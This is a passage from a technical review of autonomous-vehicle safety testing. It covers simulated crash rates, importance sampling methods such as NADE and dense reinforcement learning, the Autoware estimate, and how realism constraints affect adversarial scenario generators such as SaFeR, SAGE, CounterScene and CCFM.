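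The second result is much weaker than the first. By the paper's formula, a z of 0.88 with these rates implies a run of only about 1.3 million miles, or about four crashes. The 95 per cent interval for the simulated rate is then roughly 0.9 to 8 crashes per million miles. Four crashes can't produce the reported split of 80 per cent rear-end and 20 per cent cut-in collisions, so the split probably comes from other runs.

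For automated vehicles, the power law version had 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with a real range of 0.6 to 1.0. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference (z = 0.75), but they compared the simulated rate with the top of the range. Eight crashes at that rate implies about 6 million miles of driving, so a comparison with the bottom of the range would give a z of about 2.3, which is significant. They also say that the simulated automated vehicles crashed significantly less often per mile than the simulated humans, but with eight automated vehicle crashes and four human ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

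The Gaussian shape also probably isn't the whole explanation. No distribution can have more than 4 per cent of its values beyond five of its own standard deviations. At one highD site, the published figures imply that nearly 6 per cent of sideways accelerations were beyond five predicted standard deviations, so the network's predictions of them must have been too small. The Gaussian version used the same predictions, and larger standard deviations might have produced some crashes. NeuralNDE's main network also predicts Gaussian distributions, yet it crashed too often. Chen and colleagues suggest that NeuralNDE's probabilities of accepting crashes may offset an underestimate, but these probabilities can only reduce the number of crashes.

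The approach still has an advantage over the Michigan procedures, because nobody adjusted the curve to crash records. A match would therefore be a proper test if it were based on enough crashes and a suitable real rate. The rate of 2 per million miles covers all kinds of American roads, while highD was filmed on German motorways. Some of the fitted tails also need a physical limit. With the curve for forward acceleration at highD's sixth site, one draw in 10,000 is more than 100 standard deviations from the mean. At five draws a second, each car gets such a value about every half hour.

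### Crashes missing from the records

Police records leave out many minor crashes, so they don't give the true crash rate, which this section has so far treated as known. If drivers report only half of all crashes, a recorded rate of 3 per million miles means a true rate of 6. Simulated crash counts include every contact, however gentle, so a simulator fitted to the recorded rate would produce half as many crashes as real roads. A fairer comparison would give each simulated crash a probability of being reported, based on its severity, and compare the expected number of reports with the police records. Crashes must also be counted the same way in the simulation and the records, because counting a two-car crash once for each car doubles its contribution to the rate.

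More detailed crash data have their own gaps. In a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*, Wu (2026) combined three sources to reconstruct the last five seconds before rear-end crashes.

| Source | Crashes included | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP2 | those of about 3,300 instrumented American cars, down to light contact | very few severe crashes |
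| CISS | police-reported American crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed | few minor crashes, and few complete recordings |
| GIDAS-PCM | German crashes with injuries | few minor crashes, and movements reconstructed by software |

CISS has 1,125 rear-end crashes, but only 113 have event recorder data from both vehicles. The reconstructed German cases depend on the software and on what investigators assume about the drivers, so Wu used only the more reliable values from these cases.

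Pooling these sources would make severe crashes look far too common. Wu corrected this by weighting the crashes so that their severity matched SHRP2, which covers the widest range. Suppose 80 per cent of real crashes are minor, but a sample contains 20 minor and 80 severe ones. Giving each minor crash a weight of 4 and each severe crash a weight of 0.25 restores the right proportions. The weighting reduces precision, because the 100 weighted crashes carry only as much information as about 31 unweighted ones. Some severity levels had no cases, so Wu spread the weight of each reference crash over the most similar cases instead of using fixed groups.

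Wu then described each crash with 12 numbers. Six give the lead car's speed over time, four describe how the following driver behaves, and two set the starting speed and distance. No source had all 12, so Wu modelled the numbers in overlapping groups, combined them, simulated the results, and kept only the runs that ended in a crash after about five seconds. This selection changed the proportions again, so a second round of weighting brought the final 5,000 crashes back towards the reference data.

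In about 9 per cent of the weighted crashes in the reference data, both cars were stopped, and the driver behind then pulled away into the car in front. Few traffic models would produce such crashes. A simulated driver that follows the Intelligent Driver Model would never cause one, but a driver that ignores the car ahead, as in the Michigan procedure, could.

The thesis offers a reference for what happens in the seconds before impact in rear-end crashes without steering, the only kind it covers. An analyst could compare braking, closing speed and delta-v in a traffic simulator's own rear-end crashes with the same measures in the thesis's 5,000. The thesis can't supply a crash rate, because every scenario starts with a conflict already under way.

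Wu also explains that finding no significant difference doesn't prove two sets of crashes are alike, because with little data almost any difference can go undetected. The thesis instead proposes choosing in advance how large a difference would be acceptable, then checking whether the whole range of plausible differences falls within that limit. The power law result fails this test. If the acceptable error is 20 per cent, the simulated rate should be between 1.6 and 2.4 crashes per million miles, but four crashes are compatible with anything from 0.9 to 8. Michigan's 2.93 would need about 120 simulated crashes, or 40 million miles of driving, to pass with the same tolerance around 3.00.

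## Finding crashes faster while keeping estimates tied to real traffic

If an ego vehicle crashes as rarely as human drivers do, measuring its crash rate to within 20 per cent takes about 32 million simulated miles, almost all of them uneventful. Developers want a new estimate after every software change. Importance sampling makes dangerous moments far more common in the simulation and compensates by counting each crash as a small fraction of a crash.

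### From a plain average to a weighted one

Let x be everything the surrounding traffic does in one test, and P(x) its probability in the model of ordinary traffic. I(x) is 1 if the test ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability per test is

γ = Σ P(x) I(x)

Ordinary simulation estimates γ by drawing n tests from P and dividing the number of crashes by n. Now let q be a more dangerous distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

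γ = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

This is an average over tests drawn from q, in which a crash counts as w(x) = P(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The estimate is therefore

γ ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q

The only condition is that q must give some probability to every crash that can happen under P.

Suppose a very tight cut-in occurs in 1 test in 10,000. The ego vehicle crashes in a fifth of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so the true crash probability is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002. If the simulator instead produces the cut-in in 1 test in 10, each resulting crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. Crashes now happen in 2 per cent of tests, but the weighted estimate is still 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002.

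The gain is in the number of tests. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive the number needed for a relative margin of error β:

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (E[w²I]/γ² − 1)

E is the average over tests drawn from q, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For a 20 per cent margin, ordinary simulation (where every weight is 1) needs 4.8 million tests, and the altered simulation needs about 4,700. Both produce about 95 crashes, but the altered simulation does so 1,000 times as fast.

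If the simulator drew only tests that end in a crash, in their natural proportions, every weight would equal γ, so in theory one test could be enough to estimate it. Nobody can build that distribution without already knowing γ, but a practical one should produce frequent crashes with nearly equal weights.

### Cut-ins and braking in 2016

Zhao and colleagues took 403,581 lane changes from the Michigan recordings and modelled the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing. They described each cut-in by the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. Their program simulated 500 cut-ins, shifted the distributions of gap and time to collision towards the values that led to crashes, and repeated the process. The ego vehicle was a simple model with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. Estimating its crash rate to within 20 per cent, at 80 per cent confidence, took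 4,020 miles instead of 47.1 million.

Importance sampling accounts for only part of that reduction. The larger figure includes 7.64 miles of driving for every cut-in, while the smaller one includes only the few seconds of the cut-in itself. For conflicts, in which the ego vehicle comes within about 9 metres of the car cutting in, the number of simulated cut-ins fell 16-fold, from 5,900 to 364, but the mileage fell 2,770-fold. For crashes, 47.1 million miles corresponds to about 6.2 million cut-ins. If the crash tests were at least as long as the conflict tests, 4,020 miles covers at most 90,000 cut-ins, so importance sampling reduced the number of cut-ins by a factor of about 70 or more. Any simulator that starts each test at the cut-in would get the rest of the reduction without importance sampling.

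In a companion study, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) applied the method to one car following another. They reported that tests became 300 to 100,000 times shorter, depending on the event. This problem is harder because the program draws a new acceleration for the car ahead at every step. The program shifts each draw, then multiplies the ratios for all the steps to get the weight of the test.

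That product is a serious problem in full traffic, where dozens of vehicles act at hundreds of steps. Suppose a simulator alters 1,000 independent decisions, so that each ratio is typically 10 per cent above or below 1. Each test's weight then typically varies by a factor of more than 20 in either direction, and a few tests dominate the average.

### Altering one driver at one moment

*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) solves this with a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), which leaves nearly all of the traffic unchanged. At most one vehicle at a time departs from its ordinary behaviour, and only when it could cause a crash.

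Each second, a simulated driver on the motorway has 33 possible actions: 31 accelerations and a lane change to either side. The program takes the natural probability P(u) of each action u from the Michigan recordings, then estimates the chance that the action would lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. Because the ego vehicle's software is a black box, this calculation replaces it with a stand-in driver that follows the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing rule. The action's criticality V(u) is P(u) multiplied by the chance of a crash.

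Adding up V over a vehicle's actions gives its total criticality, C. The program alters the vehicle with the highest total, or none if every total is zero. The chosen vehicle draws its action from

q(u) = ε P(u) + (1 − ε) V(u)/C

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Here is an invented example with three actions and ε = 0.5.

| Action | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Test probability | Weight |
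|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.9899 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.172 | 0.058 |
| Cut in | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.0003 |

The cut-in now happens one time in three. The term ε P(u) keeps every natural action possible, so a poor stand-in driver slows the test but doesn't bias it. The term also limits the weight from any one altered moment to 1/ε, which is 2 here.

Liu and colleagues print a different formula in their 2026 description of the method. It omits the first term and sets ε to 3,000. They attribute that setting to the 2021 paper, but the values tested in that paper are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Because V(u)/C sums to 1 over all actions, the printed probabilities sum to 3,000. The formula also gives harmless actions zero probability. The 2026 formula is probably a misprint or an unexplained shorthand, so the 2021 version is the better one to implement.

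Feng and colleagues tested two simulated ego vehicles, one driven by rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. For the rule-driven car, the program altered about 6.5 actions per mile, or 1.7 per cent of all actions by nearby vehicles. The trained car crashed in 4.6 per cent of the altered 400-metre tests. In ordinary traffic, it would crash an estimated once per 1.54 million miles, so each crash in the altered tests had an average weight of about 3.5 millionths.

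### Learning when to interfere

A fixed ε works poorly on long trips because the weight of a test can grow very large. With ε = 0.5, the weight doubles at every altered moment in which the other driver carries on as usual. At 6.5 alterations per mile, a 400-metre test has one or two altered moments, but a 25-kilometre trip has about 100. After ten uneventful ones, a crash counts about 1,000 times as much as the same crash at the first altered moment.

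The 2023 successor, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by Feng, Sun and colleagues, replaces the fixed number with a neural network that sets the probability of the dangerous action at each critical moment, anywhere between 0.001 and 0.999. The program still uses criticality to pick the vehicle and the action. Training penalizes the network only for tests that end in a crash, and the penalty grows with the test's weight. The network therefore learns to produce crashes with small weights, which reduces the variance of the estimate.

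Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because nearly all the training data come from moments when nothing the other drivers do could cause a crash. The dense version deletes those moments and links the remaining ones together, so the result of a test is credited directly to the decisions that could have affected it. In a simpler task, where the goal was to provoke as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

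The network also handles long trips. On a three-lane motorway, the 400-metre tests required about 17,600 kilometres of simulated driving in total, and the 25-kilometre tests required about 45,000. Each of the longer tests covered 62 times the distance of a shorter one, but the total distance rose less than threefold.

### Speed-ups and their settings

| Test | Ordinary simulation | Altered simulation | Speed-up |
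|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins, 2016 | 47.1 million miles | 4,020 miles | 11,700 |
| NADE, 400 m of motorway, rule-driven car | 43.9 million tests | 87,400 tests | 500 |
| NADE, 400 m of motorway, trained car | 141 million tests | 23,200 tests | 6,000 |
| Dense learning, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million tests | 91,000 tests | 2,100 |
| Dense learning, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million tests | 1,800 tests | 940 |
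| Dense learning, German roundabout | 8.91 million tests | 3,760 tests | 2,400 |
| Dense learning, motorway test track | 25 million tests | 156 tests | 160,000 |
| Dense learning, Mcity test track | 21 million tests | 117 tests | 180,000 |

Every row after the first uses a margin of 30 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, ordinary simulation reaches that margin after about 30 crashes. The margin is loose, and narrowing it to 10 per cent would take nine times as many tests in either kind of simulation.

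The two largest speed-ups come from tests in which a real car drove on test tracks among virtual vehicles. For these tests, Feng and colleagues replaced their data-based traffic with a simpler model, a randomised version of the Intelligent Driver Model with a lane-changing rule. They explain that the full model would have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The reported range of speed-ups, from 1,000 to 100,000 times, therefore combines results from two kinds of traffic, and those from the more realistic kind are mostly near the lower end.

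The speed-ups also vary by chance. When the 2021 team repeated the tests of the trained car ten times at each of three values of ε, the average number of tests needed was between 2,270 and 9,400, not 23,200. That would raise the speed-up from 6,000 to between 15,000 and 62,000. For the rule-driven car, the same repeated tests lower the speed-up from 500 to between 240 and 390.

### When a few crashes dominate

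The formula for the number of tests squares the weights, so a few large ones can undo most of the gain. Suppose the ego vehicle from the first example also crashes when the car ahead brakes very hard, and that this is as common and dangerous as the tight cut-in. The true crash probability is then 0.00004. The designers thought only of cut-ins and left hard braking with a test probability of one in a million, which gives it a weight of 100.

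In a run of 10,000 tests, the simulator produces about 200 cut-in crashes. In 499 out of 500 runs, it produces no braking crash, so the estimate is about 0.00002, half the true value, with an apparent margin of error of only 14 per cent. In the remaining run, a single braking crash adds 100/10,000, or 0.01, and the estimate is about 250 times too high. The average over many runs is correct, but no single run gives a useful estimate. With the NADE formula and ε = 0.5, the weight of hard braking could not exceed 2. A braking crash would then occur in about one run in ten, but it would still make the estimate about five times too high.

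The first thing to check is how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. A related measure is the effective number of crashes:

(Σw)² / Σw²

where both sums cover only the tests that ended in a crash. For 200 crashes of equal weight, the answer is 200. Adding one crash with a weight of 0.3 to 200 crashes with weights of 0.001 reduces it to 2.8, because that one crash supplies 60 per cent of the total. An analyst who sees this should run more tests or change q, and should not rely on the calculated margin of error.

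The weights of all tests, with or without a crash, should also average 1, as they do in the cut-in example (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1.111 = 1). An average far from 1 suggests an error in the code or the sampling formula, or a sample that missed a few rare, heavily weighted tests.

None of these checks reliably detects a kind of crash that never appears in the sample. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023 when they trained the network on tests it had generated itself. It produced more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate came out too low. If the network leaves out an action that often leads to a crash, the resulting crashes are also missing from the tests it generates, so the omission goes undetected. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous action 1 per cent of the time.

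Where practical, the strongest check is to compare the results with those of ordinary simulation. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests and 3.15 million altered ones, and found that crash types, impact speeds and near-misses agreed within the margin of error. But at the published rates, the ordinary tests contained only about 37 crashes. Divided among several types, that is enough to detect a gross error, but too few to detect that the altered tests undercount one type by half. Near-misses are more common, so they allow a more precise comparison.

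### The Autoware estimate

In 2026, Liu and colleagues used this approach to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in their simulated version of Mcity. They ran about 3,500 laps, each ending at a crash or the finish, which took 936 hours on cloud computers. The estimated rate was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the Michigan average for human drivers.

Importance sampling isn't essential at such a high crash rate, because ordinary simulation would reach a 20 per cent margin of error in about 32,000 miles. It becomes far more valuable as a driving system approaches the safety of human drivers and the required mileage rises into the tens of millions.

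Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware through set scenarios chosen to cover a range of difficulty. It collided in 79 per cent of runs in which a pedestrian stepped into the road away from a crossing, and in none of the runs in which another vehicle cut in. These percentages are not weighted by how often each scenario occurs on real streets, so they don't measure how often Autoware would hit a pedestrian there.

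The crash rate depends on the simulated drivers as well as on Autoware. On roundabouts, for example, Autoware didn't give way to cars that forced their way in until those cars were already in its path. The number of crashes this causes depends on how often drivers do it, which follows from the error frequencies that the team had calibrated to crash records. Liu and colleagues say that simulating human behaviour realistically is still an open problem. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate leaves out any crashes that errors in its cameras and other sensors would have caused.

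Even so, the conclusion that Autoware is much less safe than a human driver is fairly secure. If the simulated drivers made ten times too many mistakes, and every crash depended on those mistakes, the corrected crash rate would still be about 100 times the Michigan average. Autoware's uncorrected rate was 15 times that of human drivers at the Ann Arbor roundabout. A tenfold error would make an estimate close to the human rate unreliable.

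Some of the findings don't depend on crash rates, because they reveal faults worth fixing however rarely the situation occurs. In one test, Autoware got stuck on a roundabout after replanning its path around another car, and its developers fixed the fault. In another, it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

### Errors that more tests don't remove

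Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they have the same expected value as estimates from their simulated ordinary traffic. Importance sampling can't show whether that traffic matches real roads.

If real drivers made the tight cut-in from the earlier example once in 1,000 tests, rather than the once in 10,000 used in the model, the correct weight would be 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The program would still use 0.001, so it would calculate a crash probability of 0.00002 when the true value is 0.0002. Increasing the number of tests from 4,700 to 470,000 would reduce the margin of error from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, but the estimate would still be ten times too low. If these cut-ins cause half of all crashes in reality, the estimated total crash rate would be 45 per cent too low.

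Errors in the traffic model matter more when simulations find crashes faster. When an estimate rests on a handful of crashes, chance is often the largest source of error. Once importance sampling has reduced the chance error to a few per cent, most of the remaining error may come from the traffic model, which the published margin of error doesn't cover.

The models in these studies probably have several errors of this kind. In the 2016 car-following study, the random part of the leading driver's acceleration follows a normal distribution, which may make extreme braking far too rare. The simulated drivers in the 2021 study never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage in an emergency, and they choose their actions independently of one another. Like the Michigan simulator by Yan and colleagues, the 2021 simulation has one-second lane changes and relies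 on a narrow selection of recordings.

An analyst can correct some of these errors without running the tests again. Each weight is a ratio of real to test probability, so if new recordings show that cut-ins are ten times as common as in the model, the analyst can multiply the weights of the affected crashes by ten. The analyst can also double or halve the assumed frequency of each manoeuvre in the same way to see how far the crash rate moves. But reweighting works only for behaviour that the simulator produced. If no simulated vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, reweighting cannot account for the crashes that would follow an emergency stop.

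## How realism constraints change the rate of finding dangerous scenarios

A developer who only wants to find faults doesn't need importance-sampling weights and can let a search program steer one simulated vehicle, the adversary, into the ego vehicle's path. Without a realism constraint, the program soon finds manoeuvres that no driver would attempt. A constraint makes the scenarios more useful but usually makes collisions harder to find. How much harder they are to find depends on how the developer measures search speed.

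### Three measures of search speed

The simplest measure is attempts per collision, which is 1 divided by the collision rate. If half of the generated scenarios end in a collision, each collision takes two attempts on average.

Many of those collisions may be worthless because no software could avoid them, such as when a car pulls out one metre in front of the ego vehicle at 50 km/h. Measuring attempts per avoidable collision excludes such cases. If 80 of 100 scenarios end in a collision but a good driver could have avoided only 20 of them, it takes five attempts to find each avoidable collision.

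The last measure is computing time, since a single attempt can take a lot of computing. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that can retry each scene up to five times, adjusting the adversary's timing and path whenever the ego vehicle avoids a collision. Against the controller that was hardest to hit of the three tested, retries raised the collision rate from 39 to 53 per cent, so the number of scenes per collision fell from 2.6 to 1.9. But the time per scene rose from 5.53 to 10.91 seconds on a machine with eight graphics cards. If those times hold for this controller, each collision took about 14 seconds of computing without retries and 21 with them. The retries may still be worth the extra time, because they find collisions that the controller avoided at first.

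### Four ways to keep an adversary realistic

Suppose the adversary is driving beside the ego vehicle and has four possible actions. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift towards the ego vehicle | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Cut in firmly | 0.0199 | 0.30 | 0.0060 |
| Lurch sideways | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

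With no realism limit, the program picks the lurch, which always causes a crash and tells the developer nothing.

A penalty lowers the score of unlikely actions. Suppose the score is the chance of a crash minus λ × (−log₁₀ of the natural probability), where the developer sets the weight λ. The lurch still scores highest if λ is below about 0.25, and staying in lane does if λ is higher. The firm cut-in is the most useful test of the four, but it doesn't score highest at any weight. Real generators have many more actions to choose from, so the chosen action changes less abruptly as the weight changes, but a small change in the weight can still have a large effect.

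A realism prior is a model of normal driving, learned from recordings, that gives the natural probability of each action. The program can multiply this probability by the chance that the action leads to a crash, then choose the action with the largest product, which here is the cut-in. By Bayes' theorem, this is the action a driver most probably took if a crash followed.

The program can also use the prior to find the n most likely actions and pick the most dangerous of those. In the example, n = 2 gives the drift, n = 3 the cut-in and n = 4 the lurch. This limit is simple to adjust but crude, because it counts actions and ignores how likely each one is.

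Rejection means generating scenarios freely and discarding the implausible ones. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the collision. The program places an adversary vehicle in contact with the ego vehicle, and a model trained on recordings predicts the adversary's path backwards in time. The program then rejects paths on which the adversary hardly moves or turns too sharply. The turning limit is 0.8, presumably in radians per metre, which would allow a radius of 1.25 metres, while an ordinary car needs about 5 metres. In the paper's test, the adversary also hit other traffic in 39 per cent of cases, so many implausible scenarios still pass the filter.

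When the filter is weak, realism constraints appear to reduce the rate of finding dangerous scenarios only slightly. In KG-ASG, traffic-rule and physical checks together lowered the collision rate only from 96.2 to 92.4 per cent, but 13 per cent of the remaining cases still broke the acceleration limit and 19.4 per cent broke the sideways limit. If those figures are shares of all scenarios, between 60 and 81 per cent of scenarios were collisions without a recorded violation. With a strict filter, finding each collision would then take 1.2 to 1.7 attempts instead of 1.1. Discarded scenarios also use computing time, so a filter that rejects nine scenarios in ten multiplies the computing time per accepted scenario by ten.

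### SaFeR with 10, 20, 50 and 100 likely actions

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of this trade-off. Its realism prior is a model that learned from Waymo recordings to give a probability to each of 3,969 actions, one for every combination of 63 accelerations and 63 turning speeds. Twice a second, the program considers only the n most likely actions and picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle. A second network estimates whether the ego vehicle could still escape a crash, and the program avoids actions that would make a crash inevitable.

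The ego vehicle repeated its recorded path when the collision rate was measured, so it couldn't react to the adversary. The divergences compare the adversary's speeds and accelerations with those of the recorded vehicle it replaced.

| Actions allowed (n) | Collision rate | Attempts per collision | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.203 | 4.9 | 0.153 | 0.471 |
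| 20 | 0.761 | 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 0.794 | 1.3 | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 0.805 | 1.2 | 0.517 | 0.796 |

(The measure is a form of Jensen-Shannon. Since 0.796 is above the divergence's maximum in nats, the paper must be using another logarithm or reporting the distance.)

Tightening the limit from 100 actions to 20 raises attempts per collision by only 6 per cent and cuts the speed divergence by more than two thirds. Tightening it from 20 to 10 is not worthwhile, because attempts nearly quadruple and the speed divergence falls by only 0.008. Cui and colleagues chose 20, which is the best of the four settings. The collision rate drops sharply somewhere between 20 and 10, and testing a few more settings in that range would have shown where.

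The collapse probably happens because the actions are so closely spaced. Neighbouring accelerations differ by only 0.16 metres per second squared, so the ten most likely actions may all be slight variations on one manoeuvre, which would leave the adversary almost no choice. The spacing also affects how strict a limit of n = 20 is, so the same limit would not be equally strict outside SaFeR. Adv-BMT uses a coarser grid, on which each action covers about eight times as much of the range of accelerations and turning speeds, so a limit of twenty actions would be much looser there.

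The limit is also weak because it checks each action separately. Suppose the adversary takes six actions in a row, each of which real drivers would choose one time in ten. Each action may be among the 20 most likely, but the three-second sequence has a probability of one in a million.

### Collisions that a driver could have avoided

In a second test, Cui and colleagues gave control of the ego vehicle to DiffusionPlanner, a learned planner that can react. The solution rate is the share of scenarios that DiffusionPlanner got through without a collision. They ran the same two tests on Adv-BMT and on a version of SaFeR without the avoidability check.

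| Generator | Collision rate | Solution rate | Product | Attempts per avoidable collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR, n = 10 | 0.203 | 0.901 | 0.18 | 4.9 to 9.6 |
| SaFeR, n = 20 | 0.761 | 0.865 | 0.66 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| SaFeR, n = 50 | 0.794 | 0.817 | 0.65 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| SaFeR, n = 100 | 0.805 | 0.801 | 0.64 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| SaFeR, n = 20, no avoidability check | 0.827 | 0.527 | 0.44 | 1.9 to 2.8 |
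| Adv-BMT | 0.915 | 0.324 | 0.30 | 3.1 to 4.2 |

If all collisions count, Adv-BMT finds them fastest, at 1.1 attempts per collision. But DiffusionPlanner avoided a collision in fewer than a third of Adv-BMT's scenarios. Multiplying the two rates implies that Adv-BMT needs about 3.4 attempts per avoidable collision, while SaFeR with n = 20 needs about 1.5.

The product is only a rough guide because the two rates come from separate tests. It assumes that scenarios that caused a collision in the first test were as easy to escape in the second as those that didn't. The last column gives the possible range without that assumption. If a share c of scenarios collided in the first test and a share s had no collision in the second, the share that did both is at least c + s − 1 and at most the smaller of c and s. SaFeR with n = 20 has a higher share than Adv-BMT over the whole range. The ranges for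 n = 20, 50 and 100 overlap too much to rank these settings.

These ranges still depend on assumptions. SaFeR's adversary picks its actions step by step, so when the ego vehicle reacts, the adversary may take a different path from the one that caused the collision. The two tests may therefore produce different scenarios from the same starting scene. A crash by DiffusionPlanner also doesn't prove that a better driver would have crashed. SaFeR has a slight advantage here because its avoidability network learned partly from simulations in which DiffusionPlanner drove the ego vehicle.

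Removing the avoidability check cut the solution rate from 0.865 to 0.527 but barely changed the acceleration divergence, which went from 0.499 to 0.501. A car can speed up and slow down just as people do and still leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a collision, so a developer who relies on realism distances has to measure avoidability separately.

### A different curve when the ego vehicle reacts

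A developer looking for faults in DiffusionPlanner would be most interested in the scenarios where it crashed. Their share is 1 minus the solution rate, which gives 9.9, 13.5, 18.3 and 19.9 per cent for n of 10, 20, 50 and 100, or 10.1, 7.4, 5.5 and 5.0 attempts per collision. By this measure, the curve no longer has a sharp bend. Tightening n from 100 to 20, which had seemed to require no extra attempts, requires 47 per cent more, and tightening from 20 to 10 requires another 36 per cent. Some of the extra crashes at looser settings may be unavoidable, but these figures can't show how many.

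The same thing happens with SAGE, a generator that Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) present in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. They trained two versions of one model, rewarding mostly danger in one and mostly realism in the other. The user sets an adversarial weight between 0 and 1, and the program blends the two networks' parameters in that proportion, with no further training. The tests used about 370 Waymo scenes. In one test, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path, and in the other, a driver trained by reinforcement learning controlled it.

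| Adversarial weight | Attempts per collision, recorded path | Attempts per collision, learned driver | Behaviour penalty | Acceleration distance | Speed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 0.332 | 1.459 | 9.313 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.483 | 1.521 | 8.471 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.429 | 2.098 | 8.088 |

(The last three columns are from the test with the recorded path.)

When the ego vehicle can't react, a weight of 0.5 seems best. It removes most of the behaviour penalty while adding less than one attempt per collision, and lowering it to 0 triples the attempts for little further gain. Against the learned driver, going from 1 to 0.5 doubles the attempts, while the difference between 0.5 and 0 is only about nine collisions and could be chance. Presumably, a car that can brake escapes the milder manoeuvres that would hit one that can't. A weight chosen on recorded paths may therefore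 produce manoeuvres too gentle to find many faults in a working driving system.

SAGE's realism measures also give conflicting results. As the weight rises, the behaviour penalty and the Wasserstein distance for acceleration get worse, but the distance for speed gets better. The most aggressive setting would therefore be the most realistic if judged by speed alone. The behaviour penalty isn't a neutral measure, because SAGE was trained to keep it low. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE's larger distances reflect coherent but rare manoeuvres. That may be right, but implausible manoeuvres would produce larger distances too.

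The blending has one exception. The training always ranks a path that breaks the map's limits, for instance by leaving the road, below every path that stays within them. This ranking kept nearly 90 per cent of paths within the limits. An ordinary penalty did worse, and with no map rule the model learned to take off-road shortcuts.

### Improving realism and collisions together

So far, more realism has meant fewer collisions because only a setting changed while the generator stayed the same. A better generator can increase both realism and the number of collisions found.

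Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, do this by choosing the adversary carefully and then changing its timing. Their program looks for the vehicle whose present behaviour is keeping the scene safe, such as a car that is waiting at a junction. For crossing paths, it scores each vehicle as

danger = relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5 seconds)

A car with a relative speed of 10 metres per second scores 6.7 if it would reach the crossing point one second after the ego vehicle, and 2.2 if it would arrive four seconds after. The program picks the highest-ranked vehicle and tries to make it arrive at the crossing point at the same moment as the ego vehicle, while the other road users react as the traffic model predicts.

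In 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public set of city recordings, CounterScene had a collision rate of 22.7 per cent over 8 to 10 seconds, compared with 12.3 per cent for an earlier generator, CCDiff. Its average path error was lower, at 1.88 metres against 2.09. The most convincing test changed only how the program chose the adversary. Random choice gave a collision rate of 10.0 per cent and a path error of 1.02 metres, while CounterScene's choice gave 11.0 per cent and 0.72 metres. One percentage point is too small a difference to matter in 100 scenes, but the drop in path error is large. A car that was already heading for the crossing point needs only a small change to become dangerous. Jing and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to timing. When they switched off the step that gradually closes the gap in arrival times, the collision rate fell from 11.0 to 7.5 per cent, while the path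 error hardly changed.

Path error is a weak measure of realism, although it shows how much the program had to change. Jing and colleagues ran 16 rollouts for each scene and kept the most dangerous, so a collision rate of 22.7 per cent means one collision per 4.4 scenes, or about 70 rollouts for each scene with a collision. The baselines also had 16 rollouts per scene, so the comparison is fair, but the rate is not comparable with one based on single attempts. On nuPlan, without retraining, CounterScene still had a lower path error than CCDiff but no longer produced more collisions. Its collision rate was 5.4 per cent after three seconds, against 14.1 for CCDiff, and both had 40.2 per cent after seven seconds.

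Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, impose the collision as a hard condition. The program chooses an adversary and a type of collision, such as a rear-end crash or a cut-in. The traffic model then builds the adversary's plan in small steps. After each step, the program adjusts the plan towards the nearest one that would produce the required contact point, angle and impact speed. In eight-second simulations, they compared CCFM with SAFE-SIM, which only nudges the traffic model towards collisions. The last column divides the time by the collision rate.

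| Dataset | Generator | Collision rate | Realism distance | Seconds per simulation | Seconds per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.63 | 128.9 | 500 |
| nuScenes | CCFM | 46.4% | 0.78 | 123.0 | 265 |
| nuPlan | SAFE-SIM | 42.1% | 0.33 | 271.4 | 645 |
| nuPlan | CCFM | 83.1% | 0.33 | 356.3 | 429 |

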